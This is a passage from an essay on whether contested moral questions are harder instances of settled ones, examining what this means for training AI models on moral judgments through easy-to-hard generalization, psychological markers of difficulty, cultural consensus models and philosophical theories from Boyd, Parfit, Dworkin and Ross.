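The moral counterpart would be that the same principle makes it wrong to skip the friend's move for a film, makes it right to skip it for a drowning child, and determines whether the woman may drive the stranger to his interview. This could be true even if nobody can state the principle. It could also be false, because considerations that matter in the settled cases may work differently in contested ones, or because nothing determines the answer in the interview case.

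A model's confidence may not reveal that a question lacks an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to mathematics problems with typically liberal or conservative claims about how society should be. They wanted very high or low truth scores for the solutions and intermediate scores for the political claims. None of the easy-to-hard or unsupervised methods they tried did this well, and confidence was comparable on the political claims and the mathematics.

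### A rule that the model represents and finds salient

Addition probably meets this condition easily in current models. Pretraining data contains a huge number of sums, most of them correct, and no particular wrong way of adding is nearly as common. To meet the condition in ethics, a model would need a concept of what a person ought to do, all things considered, and would need to settle on it more readily than on related concepts, such as what is legal, what sounds kind or what people with certain politics tend to say.

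The political alternative is a real concern. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better, including those of a classifier trained only on easy comparisons between numbers. In another experiment, the researchers gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods.

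These experiments used Llama 3.1 models without finetuning them or having them write out any reasoning. A newer model that reasons at length might do better. But many contested moral questions divide people along political lines, so developers should at least test whether a model has learned political leaning by mistake.

### Labels that rule out the rivals

Ordinary addition and clock addition give the same answer when the total is 12 or less, so a training set of very small sums fits both. Adding "9 + 5 = 14" to the set rules out clock addition. Easy sums also fit the rule "give the answer most people would write," but people sometimes get long multiplications wrong when they work by hand. A developer can exclude that rule by including some long multiplications and labeling them with a calculator.

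For ethics, the training set would have to contain settled cases where plausible moral rules give different answers. The film and the drowning child fit more than one rule about promises, though better-chosen cases might fit only one.

"What most raters would say" is harder to rule out. Raters are the people who label or grade the examples, and if they are well informed, this rule fits the settled cases as well as the correct moral rule does, since agreement is what makes those cases settled. Adding more settled cases therefore cannot rule it out. Historical cases such as slavery, which many people once accepted and almost everyone now condemns, would count against "what most people at the time would say" but would still fit "what most people would say today."

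Results on weak-to-strong generalization suggest that a model might readily learn this rival. When Burns and colleagues included the weak supervisor's answer in the text of each question, making the supervisor trivial to imitate, the student recovered about 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with roughly 20% on the original tasks. In their main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but those students had not learned to imitate small models in pretraining. Language models do learn from a great deal of human writing, however, and Burns and colleagues expect future ones to be very good at predicting what people will say.

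A model that learned the raters' rule could be useful as an opinion poll. But on a contested case, its answer would only show which side was more popular, and standard evaluations might not reveal this. For example, Wen and colleagues had their models judge which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, then scored those judgments against the majority vote of four people. A model that predicted the majority perfectly would get a perfect score, regardless of which reply was better.

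### A way to check some of the hard answers

A developer can give a model 300 random ten-digit sums and check the answers with a calculator. If all 300 answers are right, the developer can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate on such sums is below 1%. The developer does not need to understand how the model adds, or to know in advance that the other three conditions hold.

Without such a check, a failure can go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has correct labels for the cases of interest, an inadequate method may seem fine until it fails catastrophically. EleutherAI reaches a similar conclusion because its own results varied between tasks. Even a model that generalizes as intended needs verification with a signal "more reliable than naive human supervision."

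Testing easy-to-hard generalization in ethics would require a sample of contested cases with verdicts that we have better reason to trust than ordinary opinion. One possible source is cases that were once contested and have since been settled. A developer could train a model only on verdicts that people agreed on when those cases were still contested, then compare its answers on the cases with the later consensus. The pretraining data would also have to stop at that earlier date, or the model might recall how the debates turned out. Even then, a match would be evidence of good moral judgment only if people had changed their minds for good reasons.

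## What makes a moral case hard: response time, confidence and disagreement

Kordi and colleagues ranked exam questions by difficulty using a record of which answers were correct. No such record exists for contested moral cases, so researchers have to judge their difficulty by other signs, such as how long people take to answer or how often they disagree.

Hase and colleagues list five things that can make a problem harder: only people with special training can solve it, people take longer to solve it, they are less certain of their final answer, people with similar expertise disagree about it, or the experts' reliable method is costly or noisy, as scientific experiments can be. Only the item about disagreement includes the condition that people agree there is an objective solution, but the others more or less presuppose one. When a physics student is slow to solve a problem, for example,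 we assume the problem has a correct answer.

The item about a resource-intensive method hardly applies to contested ethics, because experts have no method they all accept as reliable. The other four items have obvious moral counterparts, but these may indicate something other than difficulty if we don't assume an objective solution.

### Slow answers

Psychologists have studied response times mostly with trolley cases. In the switch case, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of this, but most disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to save the same five. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction. Anyone who approves has to overcome that reaction,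 so approval should take longer.

In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas while in a brain scanner. The response times reported from the second experiment fit the prediction. In "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case, people took longer to call the proposed act appropriate than to call it inappropriate. Response times did not differ significantly in the other dilemmas. A follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), used response time to identify difficult personal dilemmas and linked them to activity in brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control.

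The researchers did not claim that the slower judgment was the better one, and they described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive." A slow approval of pushing may therefore not be like a student's slow answer to a trick question in mathematics, where careful thought corrects a tempting first response.

The response-time result also turned out to be an artifact. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues, which showed that several of the personal "dilemmas" involved a harm with no compelling justification. People rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In the genuine dilemmas, approval and disapproval took about equally long. Greene still thinks that utilitarian judgments, such as approving of killing one person to save several, depend more on controlled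 reasoning than deontological ones, such as disapproving of the killing. His evidence includes a 2008 experiment in which a distracting second task slowed only the utilitarian judgments.

In *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012), Baron and colleagues offered another explanation of response times. They applied the same statistical model that Kordi and colleagues later used for exam questions. Here a person's "ability" is their tendency to give utilitarian answers, and a dilemma's "difficulty" is how strongly it discourages such answers. In five existing data sets, people were slowest when ability matched difficulty, that is, when they were equally likely to answer either way. At that point, both answers took the same time. Otherwise, people were slower when they gave the answer that was less likely for them under the model. Across a pool of 26 experiments, the two answers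 also took equal time on average when people were equally likely to give either, although people who often gave utilitarian answers were somewhat slower in general.

Some of Greene's own data fit this account. Without the distracting task, participants took longer to give the kind of answer they gave less often. Those who often made utilitarian judgments made them faster than non-utilitarian ones, while those who seldom made utilitarian judgments were slower when they did.

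A simple model of decision-making, called a drift-diffusion model, can explain why indifference is slow. Imagine a running total that starts at zero. It drifts toward one answer at an average rate v, with random fluctuations of size s, and the person answers when it reaches either +a or −a. Then

P(answer at +a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

If a and s are both 1 and v is 2, the person gives the favored answer about 98% of the time and takes about 0.48 units of time on average. As v approaches zero, the two answers become equally likely and the average time rises to 1 unit, about twice as long, although the problem has no additional steps.

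Slowness of this kind suggests that the considerations are closely balanced for that person, but the question may still have an answer. People are also slow to judge which of two nearly equal lines is longer, even though one of them is. Long multiplication, by contrast, is slow because it takes many steps, not usually because the person is torn between two answers.

A woman deciding whether to break a promise to a friend for the sake of a stranger's job interview might be slow because she is still working out how far her friend has relied on her, or because she has worked out everything relevant and still finds the reasons about equal. We can't tell which from her response time alone. We would learn more by giving people extra time and better information and seeing whether their answers converge.

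### Low confidence

Low confidence is similarly ambiguous. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which people answered moral dilemmas while performing a demanding second task. The dilemmas varied in whether utilitarian and deontological considerations favored the same decision. Conflict between them made people less confident and made the decision feel harder, and the second task did not weaken this effect. People apparently notice such conflicts without much deliberation. If so, low confidence in a moral verdict need not mean that someone suspects a mistake in her reasoning.

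With exam questions, researchers can compare people's confidence with their accuracy. If someone is 70% confident in each of 100 answers and gets about 70 right, their confidence is well calibrated. Researchers cannot make this comparison for contested moral cases, where it is unclear even what 70% confidence would mean. Someone who reports 70% confidence that she must keep a promise might think it 70% likely that she must. Or she might be quite sure that the reasons for keeping it are only slightly stronger than the reasons for breaking it, and use the number to express how close the decision is.

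A case can be contested without feeling difficult to anyone. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate answer immediately and very confidently. Response time and confidence measure conflict within a person, but a case is contested because people disagree with each other. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012) classified dilemmas by both decision time and consensus, as measures of conflict between quick and deliberate judgment. That seems reasonable if everyone feels the same conflict and people resolve it differently. But a population divided between two firm views could produce fast answers and very little consensus.

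### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

Developers often collect labels from several raters for each example, keep the most common label and assume that the others are mistakes. This works well if each rater is more likely than not to be right and the raters make mistakes independently. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always right.

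*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that disagreement cannot always be dismissed in this way, even in a task unrelated to ethics. Raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, a rater might be asked whether "Maria left the restaurant without paying" implies that Maria did something wrong. Someone who requires strict proof would say no, since the meal might have been free, while someone who asks what is likely might say yes. Disagreements very often persisted as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings and varied the amount of context.

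Hase and colleagues cite this work to support counting disagreement as a kind of difficulty. But it also gives some reason to doubt their condition that people agree there is an objective solution. Two raters might both think the question about Maria has a correct answer while, in effect, answering different questions. Something similar could happen when people disagree about whether an act is "wrong." One person may use the word for any act with a better alternative, and another only for acts that deserve blame.

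We can't tell why people disagree just from the fact that they keep disagreeing. Suppose 70% of people say the woman must keep her promise and 30% say she may break it. There may be one correct answer that each person has a 70% chance of finding, or 70% may hold one moral view and 30% another. In both cases, asking 10,000 more people would give roughly the same split. We could distinguish the two by asking the same people again, since random mistakes would often change while settled views mostly would not. We could also look at how each person's answers to different questions fit together.

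### One answer key or two

Anthropologists have a method for this second kind of comparison. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) considers an ethnographer who asks people about part of their culture, such as which illnesses are contagious, without knowing the correct answers or how much each person knows. Its model estimates both at once. A teacher who had lost the answer key could grade a test in a similar way, because students who know the material tend to agree with each other.

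In the simplest version, all the questions are true-or-false and equally difficult. Each person i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers and guesses the rest by tossing a fair coin. If everyone's knowledge comes from the same answer key and their errors are independent, the chance that two people give the same answer is

P(i and j agree) = (1 + DᵢDⱼ) / 2

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 70%. The products of each pair's knowledge scores are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is Ana's score squared. So Ana knows 90% of the answers, Ben 80% and Carla 50%.

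These scores also determine how much to weight each person's answers. Ana is right 95% of the time, including lucky guesses, so the odds that her answer is right are 19 to 1. Ben's odds are 9 to 1 and Carla's are 3 to 1. If Ana says "true" and the other two say "false," the combined odds for "false" are 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%. According to the abstract of *Culture as Consensus*, as few as four people are enough for good results in familiar areas.

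The calculation depends on everyone using the same key, and the pattern of agreement can show when they don't. Suppose four people answer many questions about promises, each knowing 80% of the answers on their key and guessing the rest. If all four share a key, every pair agrees on 82% of the questions. But suppose two of them would break a promise for any greater good, and the other two only to prevent death or serious injury. If the two keys differ on half of the questions, pairs who share a key still agree 82% of the time, but pairs with different keys agree only 50% of the time, as they would by chance.

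Researchers usually detect such patterns with factor analysis. They correct each pair's agreement for guessing and calculate eigenvalues, which show how much of the pattern each underlying factor explains. In the example, the first two eigenvalues are 2.56 and 0 with one key, and 1.28 and 1.28 with two. By a common rule of thumb, researchers accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a different test, which measures how well the estimated key and knowledge scores predict people's actual responses.

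The eigenvalue test could easily miss a moral disagreement if most of the questions were settled. If the two keys differ on only 20% of the questions, the first two eigenvalues are about 2.05 and 0.51, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the data pass the test for a single key. Using only the disputed questions does not quite solve the problem, because the two groups would then give opposite answers and a single factor would explain the pattern perfectly. An investigator would also need to check for negative knowledge scores, which two of the four people would have in that case, as if they knew the answers and reliably gave the wrong ones.

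In experiments with dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, people who give the utilitarian answer in one type of dilemma tend to give it in other types. We would expect roughly this pattern if people used different answer keys, or weighed the same considerations differently. But it could also occur if there were a single correct key and some people were better at finding the answers. Fitting a Rasch model can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model fits equally well if we call the deontological answers correct and reverse the sign of every ability and difficulty.

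Cultural consensus theory has a similar limit, because the "correct" answers it recovers are those of the culture. A community could share one answer key and be wrong about most of it, just as everyone in a village might have the same false belief about an illness. Finding two keys would not prove that there is no moral truth either, since one group might be mistaken. But it would matter a great deal for training, because "what informed people think" would not be a single labeling rule on the contested cases, and a model trained to extend it would have to favor one group.

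### Experts who do not converge

In the sciences, experts tend to agree eventually. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and most came to accept in the 1960s that they do, as evidence from the ocean floor accumulated. If contested moral cases were hard in the same way, we might expect people who had studied them for years to come to agree too.

Philosophers have discussed trolley cases for about half a century and still disagree about them. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 63% favored diverting the trolley in the switch case and 13% opposed it. In the footbridge case, about 56% opposed pushing and 22% favored it. The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. Each case has a clear majority, but far less agreement than geologists reached.

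Philosophers' verdicts on moral cases may be less stable than one would expect of experts. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics trolley cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the other academics'. Encouraging people to pause and consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they had already held a stable opinion.

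These results count against using philosophers' verdicts as an answer key, but they are weaker evidence that no right answer exists. If people's judgments depend on the order in which they see the cases, then some of their disagreement is error or noise that better conditions might reduce, a conclusion that defenders of the analogy with mathematics can welcome. Trolley cases are also an unusual sample of contested ethics, since philosophers designed many of them to be hard to resolve.

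Trolley cases may also be hard because they are unfamiliar. In *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a set of lecture notes, Butterfill notes that few people have faced anything like the footbridge case, but most know about betrayal and situations with no good option. The components may all be familiar even though the whole is bizarre. Showing that the whole case is familiar would require identifying all its key components and showing that combining them introduces nothing unfamiliar. He also argues that expertise does not remove some limits of fast mental processes, so ethical arguments should rely on carefully controlled experiments rather than on experts' reactions to particular scenarios.

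If philosophers disagree about the footbridge because it is strange, they may agree more about ordinary but difficult cases, such as the job interview. Moral training data might then help more with the interview than trolley surveys suggest. But the order effects give some reason to check how reliable philosophers are on ordinary cases before using their labels.

### Uncertain models

Researchers can also look for signs of difficulty in language models' own answers. The best-known early attempt is MoralChoice, a survey of 28 models that Nino Scherrer, Claudia Shi and colleagues published in 2023 as *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They used 687 scenarios with a fairly obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked about each scenario in several forms and estimated how often each model chose each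 action. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some had clear preferences even there, and the commercial ones among them tended to agree with each other.

Those models are now old, but the distinction the researchers made between uncertainty and inconsistency is still useful. One can measure the uncertainty of a model's choices by their entropy:

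H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each action. With two actions, H is 1 bit if the model picks each half the time and about 0.14 bits if it picks one of them 98% of the time. But a model that always picks the first option will also seem to choose each action half the time if the researchers swap the options in half of their questions. Its entropy will then appear to be 1 bit, even though it is zero for any particular wording. This apparent uncertainty comes from the model's bias toward the first option, so it isn't evidence about the moral case.

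Newer work, such as the 2026 study of thinking mode described earlier, compares verdicts across frontier models instead. But models that learned from much the same text could easily share the same mistakes. A model's uncertainty also doesn't necessarily match the disagreement among people, and in 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that it didn't for the leading models of sentence inference. In experiments by Canavan and colleagues, models were as confident on political claims as on mathematics. If that holds more widely, a developer who sent only the low-confidence answers to people for review would miss many contested cases.

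The table lists the expected finding for each marker under each view of contested cases. In practice, a case could be both harder to work out and different in kind.

| Marker | If contested cases are merely harder | If they differ in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | People are slow because there is more to work out, and extra time brings their answers closer together | People are slow when the reasons seem balanced, and extra time leaves the disagreement in place |
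| Confidence | People are unsure whether they have found the answer, and better reasoning makes them rightly more confident | People may be unsure because values conflict, or fully confident on opposite sides |
| Disagreement between raters | Disagreement shrinks as people correct factual and logical mistakes | Disagreement remains among people who accept the same facts and make no logical mistakes |
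| Pattern across many questions | One answer key explains the answers, and people differ only in how much of it they know | Groups follow different keys, or no key predicts the answers well |
| Expertise | Experts gradually converge and can explain earlier errors | Experts understand the arguments better but continue to disagree |
| Model uncertainty | More capable models become more certain and agree for good reasons | Well-calibrated models continue to report a close call or the lack of a single answer |

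## The case that contested questions are harder instances of settled ones

Anyone who thinks contested moral cases are merely harder than settled ones has to explain why careful people keep disagreeing about them. Moral realists usually attribute the disagreement to mistakes and missing information. Some philosophers of ethics and law go further and describe ways to work out doubtful cases from clear ones.

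### Missing facts, self-interest and too little reflection

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd claims that agreement on non-moral issues would end almost all disagreement about the moral issues that come up in ordinary life. People who argue about the death penalty, for example, often disagree about whether it deters murder. Boyd counts theological questions as non-moral, which makes his claim easier to accept. He compares moral inquiry to the social sciences, where the subject is complicated, the evidence comes from events that nobody designed as experiments, and powerful groups care about the results. We don't expect quick agreement under those conditions, even on questions that have answers.

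Other realists attribute moral disagreement to people's reasoning and motives. David Brink (1989) stresses that most people have not examined their moral beliefs systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Thomas Nagel, among others, with the suggestion that self-interest distorts judgment more in ethics than elsewhere because people resist moral views that condemn their own behavior. Michael Smith (1994) expects that the right kind of argument would produce a great deal of agreement.

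John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) call these "defusing explanations" and argue that some disagreement would survive them. Their main example comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found a culture of honor among white people in the American South, where many expect a man to answer insults with violence. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, the 112 replies were more sympathetic to the killer when they came from southern employers than from northern ones, but sympathy for the thief did not differ by region.

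Northerners and southerners presumably agree about what happened in the fight, and an employer has nothing obvious to gain by excusing a stranger, so ignorance and self-interest explain the difference poorly. But the difference may not be a moral disagreement. Fitzpatrick (2014) reports in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that some critics suggest southerners are just more willing to forgive a violent act, without thinking it any more permissible.

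Doris and Plakias also cite unpublished research on a case in which the authorities can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man for murder. Chinese students tended to think that framing him was right, while American students of European descent tended to think it was wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the riot would cause suffering.

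The critics Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser think rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, provide better evidence. They did not judge harmful actions to be worse than equally harmful failures to act, although nearby urban Mayan people and Western internet users did. This looks like a difference in the labeling rule itself, because it concerns which features of an act count at all.

Fitzpatrick himself defends realism by arguing that the people in the honor and riot studies were reporting quick intuitions. Realists expect agreement only from people who have sought reflective equilibrium, the usual name for the back-and-forth between intuitions and principles that Carlsmith describes. Intuitions are where that process starts, so conflicting intuitions don't show that it would fail. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the evidence from agreement on settled cases, because most people's verdicts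 on those are quick intuitions too. Philosophers do reflect, and they have not converged on trolley cases.

Fitzpatrick also observes that both groups of students seemed to value individual liberty and social harmony. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about the wrong done to him. On this reading, the students shared these values and disagreed only about the trade-off between them. That is arguably less troubling for realism, but it is more troubling for a developer, who needs the model to get the trade-off right.

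The evidence on both sides is thin, and Doris et al. call their conclusions tentative. Many real disputes probably depend on facts or interests. However, Smyth (2021) argues that ignorance of non-moral facts will almost never explain the disagreements that should worry a moral realist. If that is right, correcting such ignorance would resolve many contested cases but leave the most troublesome ones unresolved.

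### Parfit on a young subject

Derek Parfit ends *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by suggesting that present disagreement shows little about what ethics can achieve. He thinks religious belief held back moral reasoning for most of history, so secular ethics is still at a very early stage. Because nobody can predict whether everyone will eventually agree, as in mathematics, he concludes that "it is not irrational to have high hopes."

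Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics*, doubts this account of the history. Most Western Christian thinkers held that human reason could recognize what is good, and Catholic ethics took much of its content from Aristotle. People without religious beliefs also disagree about life and death, justice and equality. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, which Rosen considers a huge moral improvement, but he notes that people in the ancient world agreed just as widely that slavery was justifiable. So the amount of agreement may not have grown, even though the prevailing view has improved.

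Parfit's argument also works better as a defense than as positive evidence. The youth of the subject makes present disagreement only weak evidence against discoverable answers, but does not make such answers more likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people would still disagree this early if contested questions have answers we can discover, and a 99% chance if they don't. Someone who starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely should then lower the chance of discoverable answers from 50% to about 48%.

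Parfit later tried to supply more direct evidence in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles, the ones that would make things go best if everyone followed them. A London Review of Books review, also titled *On What Matters*, explains his image of philosophers climbing the same mountain by different routes. In the case of the promise and the job interview, the woman would have to ask whether things would go best if people broke promises for reasons this strong. But someone who cares more about loyalty will count the damage to friendships as a greater loss, so the shared formula may only shift the disagreement to which outcome is best. Parfit accepted that failing to resolve our disagreements would be a reason to doubt that any moral principles are true.

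Even an immature field can be a good starting point. Boyd points out that seventeenth-century chemists were wrong about almost everything, but they were right that the properties of substances depend on stable particles, and this was enough to lead later chemists in the right direction. He thinks ethics had a better start, because it is no accident that people can recognize many of their own and others' basic needs. But chemists could test their theories by experiment. Rosen asks how we could tell whose moral intuitions are clouded if intuition is also how we find out.

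### Reasoning from paradigm cases

In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defend casuistry, an older method that resolves doubtful cases by comparing them with paradigm cases, whose verdicts are clear. It flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, until Blaise Pascal and others attacked it for excusing almost anything.

Jonsen and Toulmin saw a modern version of it in the 1970s, on an American commission that set rules for research on human subjects. Jonsen was a member and Toulmin advised it. The commissioners had different religious and philosophical views, but they largely agreed on which kinds of research to allow and disagreed mainly about why. This suggests that people can extend their agreement to new cases without first settling on a theory.

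A casuist thinking about the promise would start with the film, where the maxim "keep your word" clearly applies, and the drowning child, where the duty to save a life clearly overrides it. She would then compare the job interview with both. As in the film, no one's life or health is threatened, but as in the drowning, someone will suffer a serious loss unless the woman acts now.

Next, the casuist would look at the circumstances. If the stranger can afford a taxi, he hardly needs the woman's help, and the case is much closer to the film. Breaking the promise does little harm if the friend has six other helpers, but it looks more like a betrayal if the friend has nobody else and must be out of the house by noon. Examining such details could settle many versions of the case that seemed doubtful at first.

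The method stops giving an answer when the circumstances are less convenient. Suppose the stranger has no other way to reach the interview, and the friend has no other helper but could finish alone by midnight. This case resembles both paradigms in important ways, and neither shows which resemblance matters more. Jonsen and Toulmin expect such difficulties when a paradigm fits a case ambiguously or when two paradigms conflict. The early casuists likewise accepted that a case could have several "probable" opinions, meaning opinions supported by good arguments or respected authorities.

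Jonsen and Toulmin reply that experienced people can still judge such cases well, just as a doctor can diagnose an unusual illness by comparing it with typical ones. A doctor can learn which resemblances were misleading by seeing whether the treatment worked, but ethics, as Carlsmith notes, lacks that kind of feedback.

### Dworkin's ideal judge

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes the more ambitious claim that even hard legal cases almost always have right answers. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and seemed likely to change the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let Palmer inherit, citing the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. H. L. A. Hart thought judges have to use discretion when no legal rule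 settles a case, but Dworkin thought the law also contains principles, which usually determine an answer.

Dworkin explains how to decide a hard case by describing an ideal judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and knowledge. Hercules collects the relevant statutes and past decisions and constructs sets of principles that could justify them. He rejects any set that fits too little of this material, although he may treat a few past decisions as mistakes. If several sets remain, he chooses the one that gives the law the best moral justification and uses it to decide the new case. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin treats fit and moral justification as the two dimensions of a good interpretation.

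Settled moral cases could play the same role as settled law, and a large collection of them can rule out more rules than the film and drowning child cases do. Suppose a woman promised to repay a rich friend $100 today. Giving the money to a food bank would do more good, but presumably almost everyone thinks she must repay her friend. This counts against a rule that lets people break promises whenever that would do more good overall. Suppose instead that she has promised to meet a friend for coffee, and a neighbor at the airport has left his passport at home. Almost everyone would let her miss the coffee to bring it to him, although nobody is in danger. This counts against a rule that allows exceptions only to prevent death or serious injury.

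A better rule might allow her to break a promise only when keeping it would be much worse for someone else than breaking it would be for her friend. But people can interpret "much worse" in different ways, and two interpretations could lead to the same verdict on the loan, the passport and every other settled case, but different verdicts on the interview. This illustrates the main objection to Dworkin, that two interpretations may fit the settled material equally well.

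Dworkin replies that fit is not the only test, since Hercules can still ask which interpretation is morally better. A modern legal system contains so much material that exact ties would be very rare. Even when a judge cannot tell which interpretation is better, one may still be better. John Finnis objected that fit and moral justification have no common measure, so if one interpretation does better on fit and the other on justification, there may be no best one overall.

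The reply is also less convincing in ethics than in law. A judge can use morality to choose between two readings of the law, but there is nothing further to use when choosing between two readings of morality. Dworkin accepted that using morality to interpret morality is circular. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that our values support each other, so we can test a view of loyalty against our views on fairness, welfare and other values. This could narrow the choice considerably, but to reach agreement, people would also have to agree about how well each view supports the others.

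### Why settled cases may be an unfair sample

Casuists and Hercules both reason from cases that people agree on. But people may agree on these cases only because every major moral view happens to imply the same verdict. If so, there is a selection problem, because settled cases may not be a fair sample of moral questions.

Suppose three moral theories independently call each act right or wrong at random. All three will agree on about a quarter of cases. Someone who looked only at those cases could predict each theory's verdicts from the others'. On the remaining cases, any two of the theories would agree only a third of the time. Real moral views are not random, but their complete agreement on settled cases is still no evidence that they will converge elsewhere, because we chose the settled cases for that agreement.

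The proportion of cases that are settled is more informative. Boyd mentions that philosophers often claim the major theories agree on almost all actual cases, which would be far more agreement than expected by chance. He explains this by arguing that the things people need, such as friendship, cooperation and control over their own lives, tend to support each other, so a theory that puts more weight on friendship will usually recommend the same act as one that puts more weight on control. Boyd thinks this supports moral realism. But if this is why agreement is so common, we should expect many contested cases to be ones where these goods conflict. Boyd expects some of those cases to have no determinate answer.

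Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, also thinks there is little moral disagreement, but he argues that this counts against realism, because we would expect a lot of disagreement if there were moral facts independent of our minds. Whichever of them is right, a developer cannot assume that people agree on settled cases because they have all found the truth.

A selected sample can still support a sound generalization. Newton developed his theory of gravity from the motions of a few visible bodies, and it later helped astronomers find Neptune, because gravity does not depend on which planets people can see. Easy mathematics problems are also a selected sample, but people can prove the answers without relying on agreement, and the same rules of proof apply to hard problems. The selection of settled moral cases is more worrying because it tends to leave out serious conflicts between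 values, which limits what the labels can teach a model about resolving such conflicts.

### What would count against continuity

If contested cases are only harder, time and better information should bring people's verdicts closer together. Researchers could test this by having Chinese and American students discuss the riot case for several weeks and then asking for their verdicts again. Principles derived from half of the settled cases should also predict the verdicts on the other half, including the hardest ones.

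The continuity view also predicts that when moral disputes ended, it was often because people worked out what their existing commitments implied. Frederick Douglass argued this way in 1852 when he condemned slavery by appealing to the principles of the Declaration of Independence. If people instead changed their minds mainly because of economic pressure or a war, the history would support the view less.

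The most damaging evidence would be that informed, impartial and reflective people accept all the same settled verdicts, build coherent views on them and still give opposite answers about cases like the interview. A few such cases would not be a serious problem, since Boyd already allows for some, but a large share of contested cases would be. Continued disagreement alone would be weaker evidence, because Boyd thinks two moral traditions could be too far apart to resolve a question by the methods they now share, even if it has an objective answer.

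Contested cases might have right answers even if continuity fails. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends divergentism, on which one can reject relativism and still allow that in some moral disagreements nobody has made a mistake. But the existence of right answers would be little help to a developer who trains a model on settled cases. If people can reason faultlessly from those cases and still reach opposite verdicts, a model could also reason faultlessly and reach the wrong verdict.

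## Plural values and the trade-offs that settled cases leave open

Two people could accept every settled verdict, reason correctly and still disagree about the job interview. This could happen if loyalty and welfare are separate values and the settled cases don't determine how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another. Monists think there is only one, such as happiness, and that friendship or knowledge matters because it contributes to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that pluralists need not think all value systems are equally correct. They can think that loyalty and welfare both matter and anyone who ignores either is mistaken.

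### Duties that conflict

Ross's argument about promises belongs to a pluralist theory of duty. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he lists seven kinds of duty: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favors, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself, and not injuring people. He calls these prima facie duties. If an act would keep a promise, that counts in its favor, but whether the act is right also depends on everything else about it.

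Ross thinks that the general moral principles are as evident as the axioms of arithmetic, but that verdicts on particular acts are unlike anything in mathematics. If a triangle has two equal sides, it has two equal angles, and no other fact about the triangle tends to make those angles unequal. But every act, he says, has some features that tend to make it right and others that tend to make it wrong. He knows of no general rules for weighing them, so he thinks our conclusions about particular acts are only probable opinions. He compares this to judging a poem, whose beauty nobody can deduce from a list of its merits and faults.

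To show that promises matter apart from the good they do, Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thinks we should keep the promise unless the difference is much greater. Utilitarians might object that breaking it also damages trust, so keeping it does more good. Ross replies that we can add enough good to the other side that breaking the promise again does slightly more good, even counting the lost trust, and that breaking it would still seem wrong. He does not say how large the difference must be to justify breaking the promise.

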